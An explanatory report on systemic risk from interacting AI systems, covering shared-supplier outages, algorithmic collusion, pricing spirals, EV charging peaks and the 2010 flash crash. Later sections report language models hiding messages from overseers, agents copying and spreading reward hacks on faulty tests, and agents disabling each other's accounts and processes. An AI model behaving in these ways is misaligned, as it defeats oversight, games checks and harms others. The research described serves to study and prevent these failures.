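# Systemic risk from interacting AI systems: cascading failures and undetected collusion

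## What systemic risk and collusion between AI systems mean

AI systems that belong to different companies now interact every day. Pricing programs in competing shops respond to each other's prices, trading programs buy from and sell to each other, and thousands of firms send work to the same few AI suppliers. These interactions can cause harm even when each system seems sound on its own. The systems may fail together, as when one supplier's fault stops many banks at once, a danger regulators call systemic risk. They may also run smoothly at the expense of everyone else, as when rival pricing programs settle on high prices and customers pay them. Economists call this joint raising of prices collusion. Both problems are much older than AI, but AI adds speed, decisions that no person reviews, and a heavy reliance on shared software.

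### Failing together

An AI service is an AI system that one party runs and others use or deal with, such as a chatbot that a bank rents from an AI company to answer its customers. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. For example, a purchasing program is an agent if it compares suppliers, places an order and pays for it, but not if it only recommends a supplier.

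Systemic risk is the risk that many parts of a system fail together, so that the service it provides breaks down. If card payments stop at one bank for an afternoon, its customers can pay in cash or use another card, but shops close if card payments stop at every bank.

A cascade is one of several ways that parts of a system can fail together. In a cascade, each failure makes the next more likely. Suppose a fund holds £100 of shares, bought with £10 of its own money and £90 of loans, and its lenders limit its holdings to ten times its own money. If prices fall by 5%, the shares are worth £95 and the fund's own money shrinks to £5, so it has to sell £45 of shares to get back to the limit. Those sales push prices down again, and the next fund with the same limit has to sell too.

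In a common-cause failure, many systems fail at once because they share a component, supplier or model. The failure doesn't need to spread from one system to another. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers the same faulty software update, which brought down millions of Windows machines worldwide. Each machine needed repair by hand, as Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues note in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025).

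Interference is harm that occurs when separately built systems affect one another in ways no designer planned. For example, if one self-driving car pulls over to the right for an ambulance and another pulls over to the left, together they can block the road, though either car alone would have let the ambulance through.

### Ten banks and one supplier

Average reliability, the uptime figure that suppliers advertise, gives no information about how likely systems are to fail together. Suppose ten banks each use an AI service that has a 1% chance of being down on any given day. If they use ten different suppliers whose outages are independent, the chance that all ten are down on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If they all use one supplier and have no backup, the chance is 1%, or three to four days a year. The expected number of banks down on any given day is 0.1 in both cases, because expected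 values add up the same way whether or not the outages are linked.

| On any given day | Ten independent suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of banks down | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one bank is down | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that two or more are down | 0.4% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten are down | 10⁻²⁰ | 1% |

Counting incidents could mislead a regulator, because the more dangerous arrangement, a shared supplier, produces fewer of them. In the second row of figures, at least one bank is in trouble on about 35 days a year with separate suppliers, compared with fewer than four with a shared one.

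Sharing a single essential component is enough to make a total outage much more likely. Suppose a component that all ten banks use causes a tenth of each bank's outages, and the rest come from the bank's own faults. The chance of a total outage is then about 0.1% a day, still 10¹⁷ times what it would be if the banks' outages were fully independent.

### Five sources of risk in finance

Cecchetti and colleagues wrote as advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole. They trace systemic risk in finance to five sources, all of which predate AI, and ask how AI might contribute to each one.

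A liquidity mismatch occurs when an institution owes money on demand but holds assets that are hard to sell quickly. A bank, for example, takes deposits and makes long-term loans. Depositors ignore the bank's health until news alarms them, and then they all withdraw at once. If many firms have taken positions on the advice of an AI model that nobody fully understands, the discovery of a flaw in the model could start a similar rush.

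Common exposures arise when many institutions face the same risk, such as a wave of mortgage defaults. Interconnectedness is the web of claims between institutions, through which a default can spread from one lender to the next, or from one large hub to every institution tied to it. Cecchetti and colleagues worry that firms relying on the same model would have a common exposure without any contract between them, and that traditional stress tests would miss it because they map what banks owe each other. Herding occurs when traders take the same side because they follow one another. Firms that share a model would act alike even without herding, so hiding traders' moves from each other would not prevent it.

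Lack of substitutes means that a critical service has very few suppliers, as with Visa and Mastercard in retail payments. Large AI models cost so much to develop that few companies can enter the market, and switching suppliers is also expensive for customers. Leverage, the last source, is the use of borrowed money, which forced the fund above to sell. Leverage also amplifies booms, because rising prices make borrowing easier and the borrowing raises prices further. If many indebted firms use models that react similarly to bad news, the firms will tend to sell at the same time.

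The advisers then match eleven features of present-day AI to the five sources. The difficulty of monitoring AI systems bears on all five, while the concentration of suppliers and the uniformity of models each bear on four. These matches are expert judgement, and the advisers don't estimate how large any effect is. They say flash crashes like that of May 2010 have so far passed quickly and hurt few institutions, but that AI could bring the same speed to other parts of finance.

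### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Other failures depend on the agents' goals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts these failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. The blocked ambulance comes from one of their experiments with language models, which are AI models that are trained on text and can follow written instructions. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, with cars yielding to the right, and another on Indian rules, with cars yielding to the left. In 40 simulated scenes, the pair failed to clear a path 31 times. Copies without this training failed twice. The researchers chose clashing rules on purpose, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often it would occur on real roads.

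Conflict occurs between agents whose goals differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues define it broadly, as any outcome in which at least one agent could have done better without another doing worse. This includes wars, lawsuits and overfishing. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues had 15 language models manage a shared fishery, a common pasture or a limit on pollution. The best model kept the resource from running out in only 54% of runs.

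In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete. Hammond and colleagues expect progress in AI to reduce much miscoordination, because agents that communicate well and predict each other accurately should coordinate better. But they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because agents will become better at pursuing interests that still differ from what people want. A supplier's outage fits none of these categories because it doesn't result from anyone's goals, and the researchers deal with correlated failures separately.

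### What counts as a collusive price

Two car parks stand side by side, and an extra car costs neither of them anything. Suppose that a car park charging *p* pounds a day, while its rival charges *r*, fills 120 − 20*p* + 10*r* spaces. The competitive price is the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price, given its rivals' prices, in a single round of competition. Here it is £4. Each car park fills 80 spaces and takes £320, and while its neighbour stays at £4, any other price would bring in less. (Competition does not drive the price to zero because some drivers prefer one site to the other.)

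The monopoly price is the price a single owner of both sites would choose. At that price, £6, each site fills only 60 spaces but takes £360. If the sites have separate owners, either one can raise its takings to £405 by cutting its price to £4.50, which fills 90 spaces and reduces the neighbour's takings to £270. So £6 lasts only if each owner expects to lose more later, once the other has responded, than a cut would gain today.

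The owners collude explicitly if they settle on £6 over the telephone, because they restrict competition by an agreement reached through communication. Collusion is tacit if they keep prices above £4 without communicating an agreement. The driver pays the same in either case, but explicit collusion is easier to investigate because the telephone call leaves a record and a witness who may talk.

Two pricing programs can each learn by trial and error that price cuts provoke price cuts, and so keep prices high without leaving evidence of an agreement. The high price is weak evidence by itself, since the owners can point to strong demand or rising costs, and a competition authority has no formula for calculating what the price would be without collusion. Intent is just as hard to prove. Hammond and colleagues point out that it is hard to ascribe any intention to a simple algorithm, and that its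 developers may not have intended collusion either, because a program can learn to collude simply because it is profitable. They add that existing legislation may not cover such cases. A prosecutor who has to prove an agreement has little evidence to present if nobody made one.

More capable systems also make it harder to distinguish explicit from tacit collusion. Two programs may act in step without exchanging messages because the same process produced both. Language models can also hide messages in innocent-looking text, so finding nothing suspicious in two agents' correspondence doesn't rule out collusion. In an experiment that Motwani and colleagues published in 2024, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an overseer 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 18% of the time, while the older GPT-2 showed no such ability. All three models are now obsolete, but success rose with capability even though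 the overseer was as capable as the sender.

### How far finance uses AI now

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published the most recent detailed survey of AI use in UK finance, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the survey's 196 respondent firms use AI, compared with 75% in 2024, though the two samples differ. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% have deployed AI agents.

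That last figure includes many systems that only advise, because the regulators count them as agents. About 80% of firms have agents that support a person's decision. Only 46% have agents that carry out actions within preset rules, 22% have agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2% have agents that start and complete actions with little supervision. Even including plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expect to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

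Worldwide figures show a similar pattern. In April 2026, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance reported in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* that 52% of financial firms were adopting agentic AI, with 29% running pilots and 23% in more mature use. More than half of the firms in the sample were fintechs, which adopt agents sooner than traditional institutions, so the 52% figure probably overstates adoption among large banks.

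Financial firms use autonomous AI less for trading decisions than for other work. Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change*, a June speech for the Bank of England, that trading firms mostly use it for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. In November the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed a Financial Times report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself (*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, 2026). However, firms have for many years used conventional trading algorithms, which follow fixed instructions and place orders far faster than any person. The Bank of England told Parliament's Treasury Committee in 2026 that risks from advanced AI were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms deployed more of it.

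Dependence on shared suppliers is much more widespread than autonomy. DIGIT reports that the three largest providers hold 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that UK firms reported. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems firms rate as most important, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of firms claim deep knowledge of the systems they buy, compared with 77% for those they build, and 81% rely on the vendor's assurances and contract.

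In the Cambridge sample, 76% of firms use models from OpenAI and 57% use models from Google, so at least 33% must use both. Using both may reduce the effect of an outage if a firm can move its work from one supplier to the other. *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 use its model Claude, which is close to the ten banks in the calculation above. But a bank that uses a supplier may still be able to work without it. Barclays runs 120,000 client emails a day through Claude, and a bank can keep operating if its email is slow for a day. Adoption surveys rarely cover which of a bank's functions would stop if a supplier failed.

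## Interference between systems built separately: a $23.7 million book, car chargers and AI agents

Systems can interfere with each other wherever they act on the same price, power line or piece of work, even if they don't share a supplier. Chiodo and Müller (2025) call this "algorithmic collision" in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*. They worry most about systems whose owners don't know of each other, because neither owner can then test the two systems together.

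### Two multipliers and a book about flies

In spring 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory looked on Amazon for Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, which was out of print. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen followed the page for more than a week and worked out how the two sellers set their prices. The AI Incident Database reprints his account in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

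Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Both rules make some business sense. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a tiny margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract an order, which it would then fill by buying profnath's cheaper copy.

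One full round multiplies bordeebook's price by 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684, which is growth of 26.8% a day. On the day the researcher found the listing, bordeebook was asking about $2.2 million. Ten rounds later the price was:

$2,198,177 × 1.2684¹⁰ ≈ $2,198,177 × 10.78 ≈ $23.7 million

Without rounding, the result is within $100 of $23,698,655.93, the peak that Eisen recorded on 18 April. (Chiodo and Müller give profnath's multiplier as 0.9963, but that would have led to only about $23.2 million. Anderson, in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, also reported 99.83% at the time.)

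Prices climb without limit if the product of the two multipliers is above 1, and sink towards zero if it is below 1. Neither seller could calculate the product without knowing the other's rule, but either could have stopped the climb by giving its program a maximum price. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. At the same rate, a climb from $134.97 to the peak would take 51 days, so the programs had probably been raising prices for weeks before anyone intervened. The reset may not have ended the loop, because Anderson found the price back up at $237.19 on 23 April.

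The spiral did little harm, since buyers could get a used copy for under $40. It was also slow. Chiodo and Müller calculate that if the sellers had repriced ten times a second, a $20 book would have passed $2 million in under five seconds. Trading programs do react to each other that quickly, and they contributed to a much more costly loop in the flash crash of 2010.

### Car chargers that start together

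Unlike the booksellers' programs, which reacted to each other, car chargers can cause trouble by all responding to the same hour of cheap electricity.

Chiodo and Müller describe a hypothetical case in which each electricity company switches on its customers' appliances when it expects demand to be lowest. If every company's software picks 2am, demand jumps at that hour and, in the worst case, sets off a cascade of blackouts. British grid operators already handle a similar surge when a popular television programme ends and viewers switch on their kettles. They can prepare for that by checking the broadcast schedule, but they have no equivalent for what competing companies' software will do.

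Far more power could be involved than with kettles. In *Resilient Electric Vehicle Charging* (2022), a study for Britain's grid operator, National Grid ESO, the engineering company Sygensys put the combined capacity of electric cars and home heat pumps at over 100 gigawatts by 2030, and eventually over 300. The grid could never supply all of that at once, but it doesn't normally have to, because people plug in at different times. Sygensys expected that, without smart charging, about one car in eight would be charging at the evening peak. Smart charging moves the load to cheaper hours, which can remove this natural spread.

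Meter readings already show this happening. Rowland's *The emerging EV overnight demand peak* analyses a typical week in November 2024 for 854 British homes that share their data with Energy Systems Catapult, a research centre. In the 446 homes without an electric car, demand peaked between 17:00 and 17:30. In the 408 homes with an electric car and charger, the biggest spike came in the middle of the night. It was sharpest at 00:30, when a popular tariff's cheap period began, and demand fell steeply when that period ended at 05:30. Across the whole sample, where about half the homes had an electric car, the night peak was twice as high as the evening peak. The sample is far from typical, because only around 3% of British homes had a charger when Rowland was writing. It is also impossible to tell from the readings which cars were charged by software that seeks the lowest price and which by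 a timer the owner had set.

In *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025) studied when the night peak becomes a problem. They collected charging data from 96 homes, where a company scheduled the charging to fit each household's tariff, and used it to simulate two local networks with 120 and 205 homes. As they raised the share of homes with electric cars, a new peak formed at about 01:00. It matched the evening peak when between 20% and 30% of homes had electric cars, and exceeded it above that share. In the most extreme simulations, it was four times as high.

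The threshold was 30% in all twelve versions of the network they tried, whether the cars were near the local transformer or far from it. So the timing of the charging caused the peak. The results may agree exactly on 30% partly because the shares they simulated were widely spaced. The researchers call the effect herding, though the chargers respond to similar prices rather than to one another.

### Britain's ten-minute random delay

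Britain put a countermeasure into law before most of this evidence appeared. Under *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, a new home or workplace charger must by default wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its charging rate. It draws a new delay each time, to the nearest second. The maximum must be remotely adjustable, to as much as 1,800 seconds. The owner or driver can override the delay, and it doesn't apply if something else has already added an equivalent one or while the charger is providing certain balancing services to the grid.

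If 10,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts each start at exactly 00:30, demand jumps by 70 megawatts at once. With random delays of up to ten minutes, it rises by about 7 megawatts a minute, which gives power stations and batteries time to respond. But by 00:40 all 10,000 cars are charging, and demand has still risen by the full 70 megawatts. Charging usually takes hours, so even the 30-minute maximum delay would barely lower the peak. The rule smooths the sudden jump, but it would do little about the peak in Samende and colleagues' simulations, which comes from total load.

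The same regulations require chargers to have default off-peak charging hours. Sygensys listed fixed "economy" periods of this kind among the possible causes of synchronised demand and recommended avoiding them. The regulations therefore encourage cars to charge in the same hours but stagger their starts by a few minutes.

There is little evidence of how well the delay works in practice. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Charging Process Evaluation* (2024) found that over 90% of charger models on sale in early 2023 had the required features other than security, according to manufacturers' own descriptions. It described use of the delay as "immature" and found that consumers were more likely to ignore smart features than to override them. Ignoring the delay should matter little, because it is on by default. The evaluation covered how the rules came into force, and the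 department left their effects to an interim study due by 2025 and a final one due by 2027. Half-hourly readings like Rowland's are too coarse to show whether the delay works, because they can't distinguish a jump from a ten-minute rise.

Lowering the peak itself requires chargers to run at different hours. Rowland suggests tariffs whose cheapest times vary from home to home. Samende and colleagues propose that the local network operator assign a band of capacity to each company that schedules charging, pay it for staying within the band, and add a bonus for spreading demand more evenly. They explain how the payments would work but don't quantify how far the peak would fall. Meanwhile, the UK government's *Draft Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* would extend the random delay from chargers to other smart appliances, including electric heating.

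### AI agents that copy a cheat

AI agents can synchronise as chargers do, even without a price to respond to. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the company describes an experiment in which agents built on its models had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that resubmitted requests 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same moment gave a branch of their shared project exactly the same name. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and often different underlying models. (How far this similarity carries over to trading is a separate question, which researchers have tested in simulated markets.)

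These agents acted alike because they were similar, but agents can also change their behaviour after seeing what others do. Vaid (2026) studies this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a pass mark by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six AI models, recording the design and predictions of each experiment beforehand. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

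Every agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that only a wrong answer could pass. The instructions forbade workarounds and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer. Only 7% of agents did this when they worked alone.

Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16, with a file showing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check marked each submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those whose file held only honest work. Vaid did not prompt these first cheats, but a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted seems to have encouraged them. When single agents saw that sentence and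 no teammates' work, 30 of 68 cheated.

The "accepted" label itself made agents much more likely to copy a cheat. In one experiment, adding a line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. When Vaid had an AI reviewer check the code, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheats afterwards still cheated. The label may act as permission, as Vaid argues, but a teammate's cheat was also the only example of code that passed, because every honest solution failed the faulty test.

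Vaid's largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the rounds, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Where the planted honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating reached only 12%.

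The comparison of 44% with 2% is weaker evidence of copying than the team experiments, in which Vaid controlled exactly what each agent saw. In the networks, Vaid chose where the first cheat appeared but not which agents cheated later, and some cheated before any neighbour had. Cheating also depended heavily on the task, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

The choice of model matters at least as much. The network experiment and most of the others used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Seeing one accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% in the older gpt-4.1, but only from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid didn't test a network that mixed models, so it is unknown whether agents that don't copy would slow the spread of cheating or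 be bypassed.

Cheating spread in a similar way at Google DeepMind, though no one had planted the cheat. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures, and one of them found a way to exploit the grading program. The trick spread in 27 minutes, and a quarter of the agents reported it.

### From one company's agents to many firms

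Unlike services run by different firms, the agents in each of Vaid's networks shared a model, a set of instructions and a problem, and each could read its neighbours' code. An insurer's claims agent normally can't see how a rival's agent handles claims, or whether anyone approved the result. So the 44% isn't an estimate of how fast bad practice would spread through an industry. Imitation is more plausible where agents from different firms can read the same material, such as open-source code or public marketplace listings. The more general finding, that an agent's behaviour alone is a poor guide to its behaviour among other agents, is still relevant to firms that test a service by itself before buying it.

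An error can also spread without any imitation when firms pass work to each other. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, gives the example of a company hiring a new employee. A personnel agent processes the appointment, an IT agent sets up computer access and a finance agent arranges the pay. Suppose the personnel agent records a three-month contractor as permanent staff. The IT agent then grants access with no end date, and the finance agent adds the contractor to the pension scheme. Both do their jobs properly, but the mistake is now in three systems, and anyone who checks one against another will find they agree.

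Adding a second check may help less than expected. If two agents each catch 90% of errors independently, 1% get past both, but if they run on the same model and overlook the same errors, 10% do. Reid and colleagues list such shared weaknesses among six ways groups of agents fail. Another is conformity, when agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently.

They advise testing the whole group in stages, starting with simulations and gradually increasing its exposure to real work. They limit this advice to a single organisation that controls how all its agents are set up. When the personnel agent belongs to a recruitment firm and the finance agent to a payroll company, each firm can test only its own agent unless the other cooperates.

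### Would registers and licences help?

Chiodo and Müller propose a public register of important automated systems, so that regulators can see which systems different firms are running. It would record what each system does, who controls it, where it operates and how it behaves. To limit the burden and protect trade secrets, the register could cover only large or risky systems, or begin with the government's own. The companies or individuals who develop and deploy such systems would need a licence, which would require training and an exam and could be revoked. Systems that interact with others would also need monitoring and an automatic shutoff that trips when their activity suddenly changes.

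Chiodo and Müller argue that even partial coverage would deal with many collisions, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of systems. Among *n* systems there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 systems form 190 pairs and 100 systems form 4,950. Halving the number of systems cuts the number of pairs to about a quarter. By the same reasoning, they say, dealing with 70% of systems deals with 91% of collisions.

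That figure is right only if dealing with one system makes every pair that includes it safe. The table shows the count for 100 systems, and the stricter count if both systems in a pair must be on the register.

| Systems on the register | Pairs with at least one on it | Pairs with both on it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 1% |
| 50 | 75% | 25% |
| 70 | 91% | 49% |

The more generous column is often the right one for a shutoff. The price of the fly book, for example, would have stopped rising if either seller's program had stopped. The last column is more accurate for a register, because predicting the spiral required knowing both multipliers. The formula also treats all pairs alike, though most never interact and a few matter a great deal. It doesn't fit the car chargers at all, because they overload a network through their total demand, not through interactions between pairs.

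Even a complete register would only list which systems are present, and how well anyone could predict their interactions from it depends on the kind of system. If the booksellers' two multipliers had been published, simple arithmetic would have been enough to predict the result. A register of chargers would be useful even without any detail about their software, since Sygensys complained that manufacturers and others had little or no obligation to tell grid operators how many devices there were, where they were and how they behaved. Agents based on language models are much harder to describe in advance. An entry for Vaid's main agent could have accurately stated that it cheated 7% of the time when tested alone, but that would have given a reader no reason to expect a rate of 94%.

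Learning that another system is present does not guarantee good behaviour either. Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to convert one program into three different programming languages, without telling them about each other. The agents soon detected one another, acted as though the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began disabling each other's accounts and killing each other's processes. With the model Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking out the others or were never settled. Agents often reached a truce after recognising that the others had conflicting instructions, so a register listing each agent's current task might help more than one listing only its owner.

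Licensing on the scale that Chiodo and Müller have in mind doesn't exist, but Britain is considering a narrow version. The UK government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* proposes a licence for companies that manage the electricity demand of household car chargers, heat pumps and batteries, with conditions to protect consumers and the grid. Testing only whether each company's own software works would not detect interference, since both booksellers would have passed. Conditions about shared effects, such as a limit on how much load a company may switch at once, would address the problem more directly.

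Automatic shutoffs act fastest and don't require anyone to predict the interaction, but they need a sign of trouble that one system can detect by itself. For the booksellers, that sign could have been a price above a set maximum. A car charger that starts at 00:30 is behaving normally even if many others start at the same time, so its own behaviour gives no sign of trouble. Shutoffs can also synchronise. Sygensys warned that the protective settings in popular smart devices could make large numbers of them switch off together after a grid disturbance, causing the kind of sudden change in demand that the random delay is meant to prevent.

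## The flash crash of 2010 and the trading halts that followed

On 6 May 2010, trading programs in the United States fell into a loop like the booksellers', but this one involved many firms and lasted only minutes. US share indices, already down about 4% on the day, dropped another 5–6% and recovered almost as quickly. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, investigated this "flash crash". MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of their joint report.

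### From 2:32 to 3:00 in the afternoon

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis as insurance, because it gains on the contracts if share prices fall. Each contract was worth about $55,000.

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. New York time, the value of orders waiting to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. Waiting orders absorb sales, so the fewer there are, the further a given sale pushes the price down.

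At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the same company had combined manual trading with programs that accounted for price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

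High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very often but hold little at any moment, probably bought many of the first contracts the fund sold. They built up a holding of about 3,300, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44 while the fund was still selling. The E-mini fell about 3% in four minutes. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between related assets, spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheap E-minis and selling the matching shares.

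With few other buyers left, the fast traders passed contracts back and forth to each other. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Trading volume was high, but unfilled buy orders had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The price fell another 1.7% in those few seconds.

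At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, automatically paused trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) explains that this safeguard pauses the market if a chain of stop orders, which turn into sales once the price falls to a set level, would move the price too far. For the E-mini, the limit was six index points, or about 0.6% at that day's low. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopened with an auction. The price steadied and soon began to rise.

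Individual shares went through a second crisis as the E-mini recovered. The sudden fall had triggered automatic pauses in many firms' trading systems so that staff could check whether the prices were real and how much the firm stood to lose. Some firms feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet, while others feared that exchanges would later cancel some of their trades and leave them with shares they had meant to sell on. Each firm had good reason to stop trading, but so many stopped together that some shares had no real buyers.

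Orders to sell at any price then met "stub quotes", placeholder prices far from the market that dealers post only to meet an obligation to keep quoting. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices, and the exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed. But over 98% of the roughly 2 billion shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

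### A selling program that speeds itself up

The program's volume target created a loop, because its own sales led other traders to trade more and the extra volume told it to sell faster. A toy model illustrates this, though it isn't an estimate of what happened on 6 May. Suppose a program sells 9% of everyone else's volume, and each contract it sells creates *k* further trades as others pass it on. If *V* is the volume that would have occurred anyway, the program's sales *S* are:

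S = 0.09(V + kS), so S = 0.09V / (1 − 0.09k)

With *V* at 10,000 contracts a minute, the results are:

| Further trades per contract sold (*k*) | Program's sales per minute (*S*) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 900 |
| 5 | 1,636 |
| 10 | 9,000 |

The real program based its sales on the previous minute's trading volume, so it would have reached such a level in steps. With *k* = 5, it would sell 900 contracts in the first minute, 1,305 in the second and 1,487 in the third. If *k* is above about 11.1, sales grow without levelling off until something else stops them, such as the program running out of contracts.

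The model leaves out prices, and real traders don't pass contracts on at a constant rate. But Kyle, who co-wrote the 2017 study, describes the same mechanism in slides titled *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*. Kyle argues that the burst of trading among fast traders sped up the sale and probably increased its temporary effect on the price. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 2:45, or about 2,700 a minute, and the other 40,000 in about six minutes, or nearly 7,000 a minute. A minimum price would have stopped the loop, as a maximum price would have for the booksellers.

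### The dispute over causes

The regulators didn't name the seller, but MarketWatch reported that many people blamed Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* includes a statement in which the company said it had traded about 1% of the day's 5.7 million contracts and believed it was one of 250 firms trading E-minis during the sell-off. Its share of the whole day's volume is irrelevant because the damage took minutes. The company argued more convincingly that the price rose during part of its sale. It sold more than half of the 75,000 contracts after the price hit its low, and at a faster rate than before, so heavy selling alone didn't determine the price.

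The company was not the only large seller. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their positions, rather than trading in and out, sold at least 80,000 contracts net. The program accounted for less than half of that. Investors on the other side bought only about 50,000.

In a June 2010 survey mentioned in slides on *The Flash Crash*, over 80% of US retail financial advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to the turmoil. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this with records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. They identified high-frequency traders from their behaviour on the first three days, then compared, second by second, how the group's holdings moved with prices before and during the crash. They found no significant change in this pattern while prices fell, but the pattern did change for slower market makers, who usually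 buy when others sell.

Together, the fast and slow intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000. Kyle argues that the fast traders were also too small to have caused the crash. They could still make it worse without changing their behaviour. Fast traders tend to trade just before the price moves. On 3–5 May they made 34% of purchases at sellers' posted prices, but 58% of the last purchases before a price rise. They also sell quickly whenever their holdings grow. In a calm market someone else soon buys, but on 6 May the fast traders were competing with the fund for the few buyers left. Testing their programs on the three previous days would not have revealed this problem.

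In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, the US Department of Justice brought a case against Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader based in London. He faced 22 criminal counts, including fraud and market manipulation, according to Encyclopedia.pub. Sarao had placed thousands of E-mini orders that he planned to cancel, a practice called spoofing. Large sell orders lead other traders to expect a fall in price and lower their own prices, and the spoofer can profit from the move. Chiodo and Müller call this part of the trigger, because fast trading programs reacted to the orders as if they reflected a real change in the market.

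Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, but the plea doesn't establish how much of the crash he caused. He had spoofed on many other days without a crash. His orders may have weakened the market before 2:45, but they don't explain why so many firms then stopped buying individual shares, which produced the most extreme prices of the day.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A faulty program can also do great damage without any feedback loop between firms. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US share-trading firm, lost about $460 million in 45 minutes. As Chiodo and Müller explain, a technician had failed to copy new code to a server. The system no longer recorded completed orders as complete, so it kept placing them again. The loss wiped out 75% of the firm's equity value, and Knight was soon taken over.

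According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, the firm had updated only seven of its eight servers. The eighth turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. During the emergency, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse.

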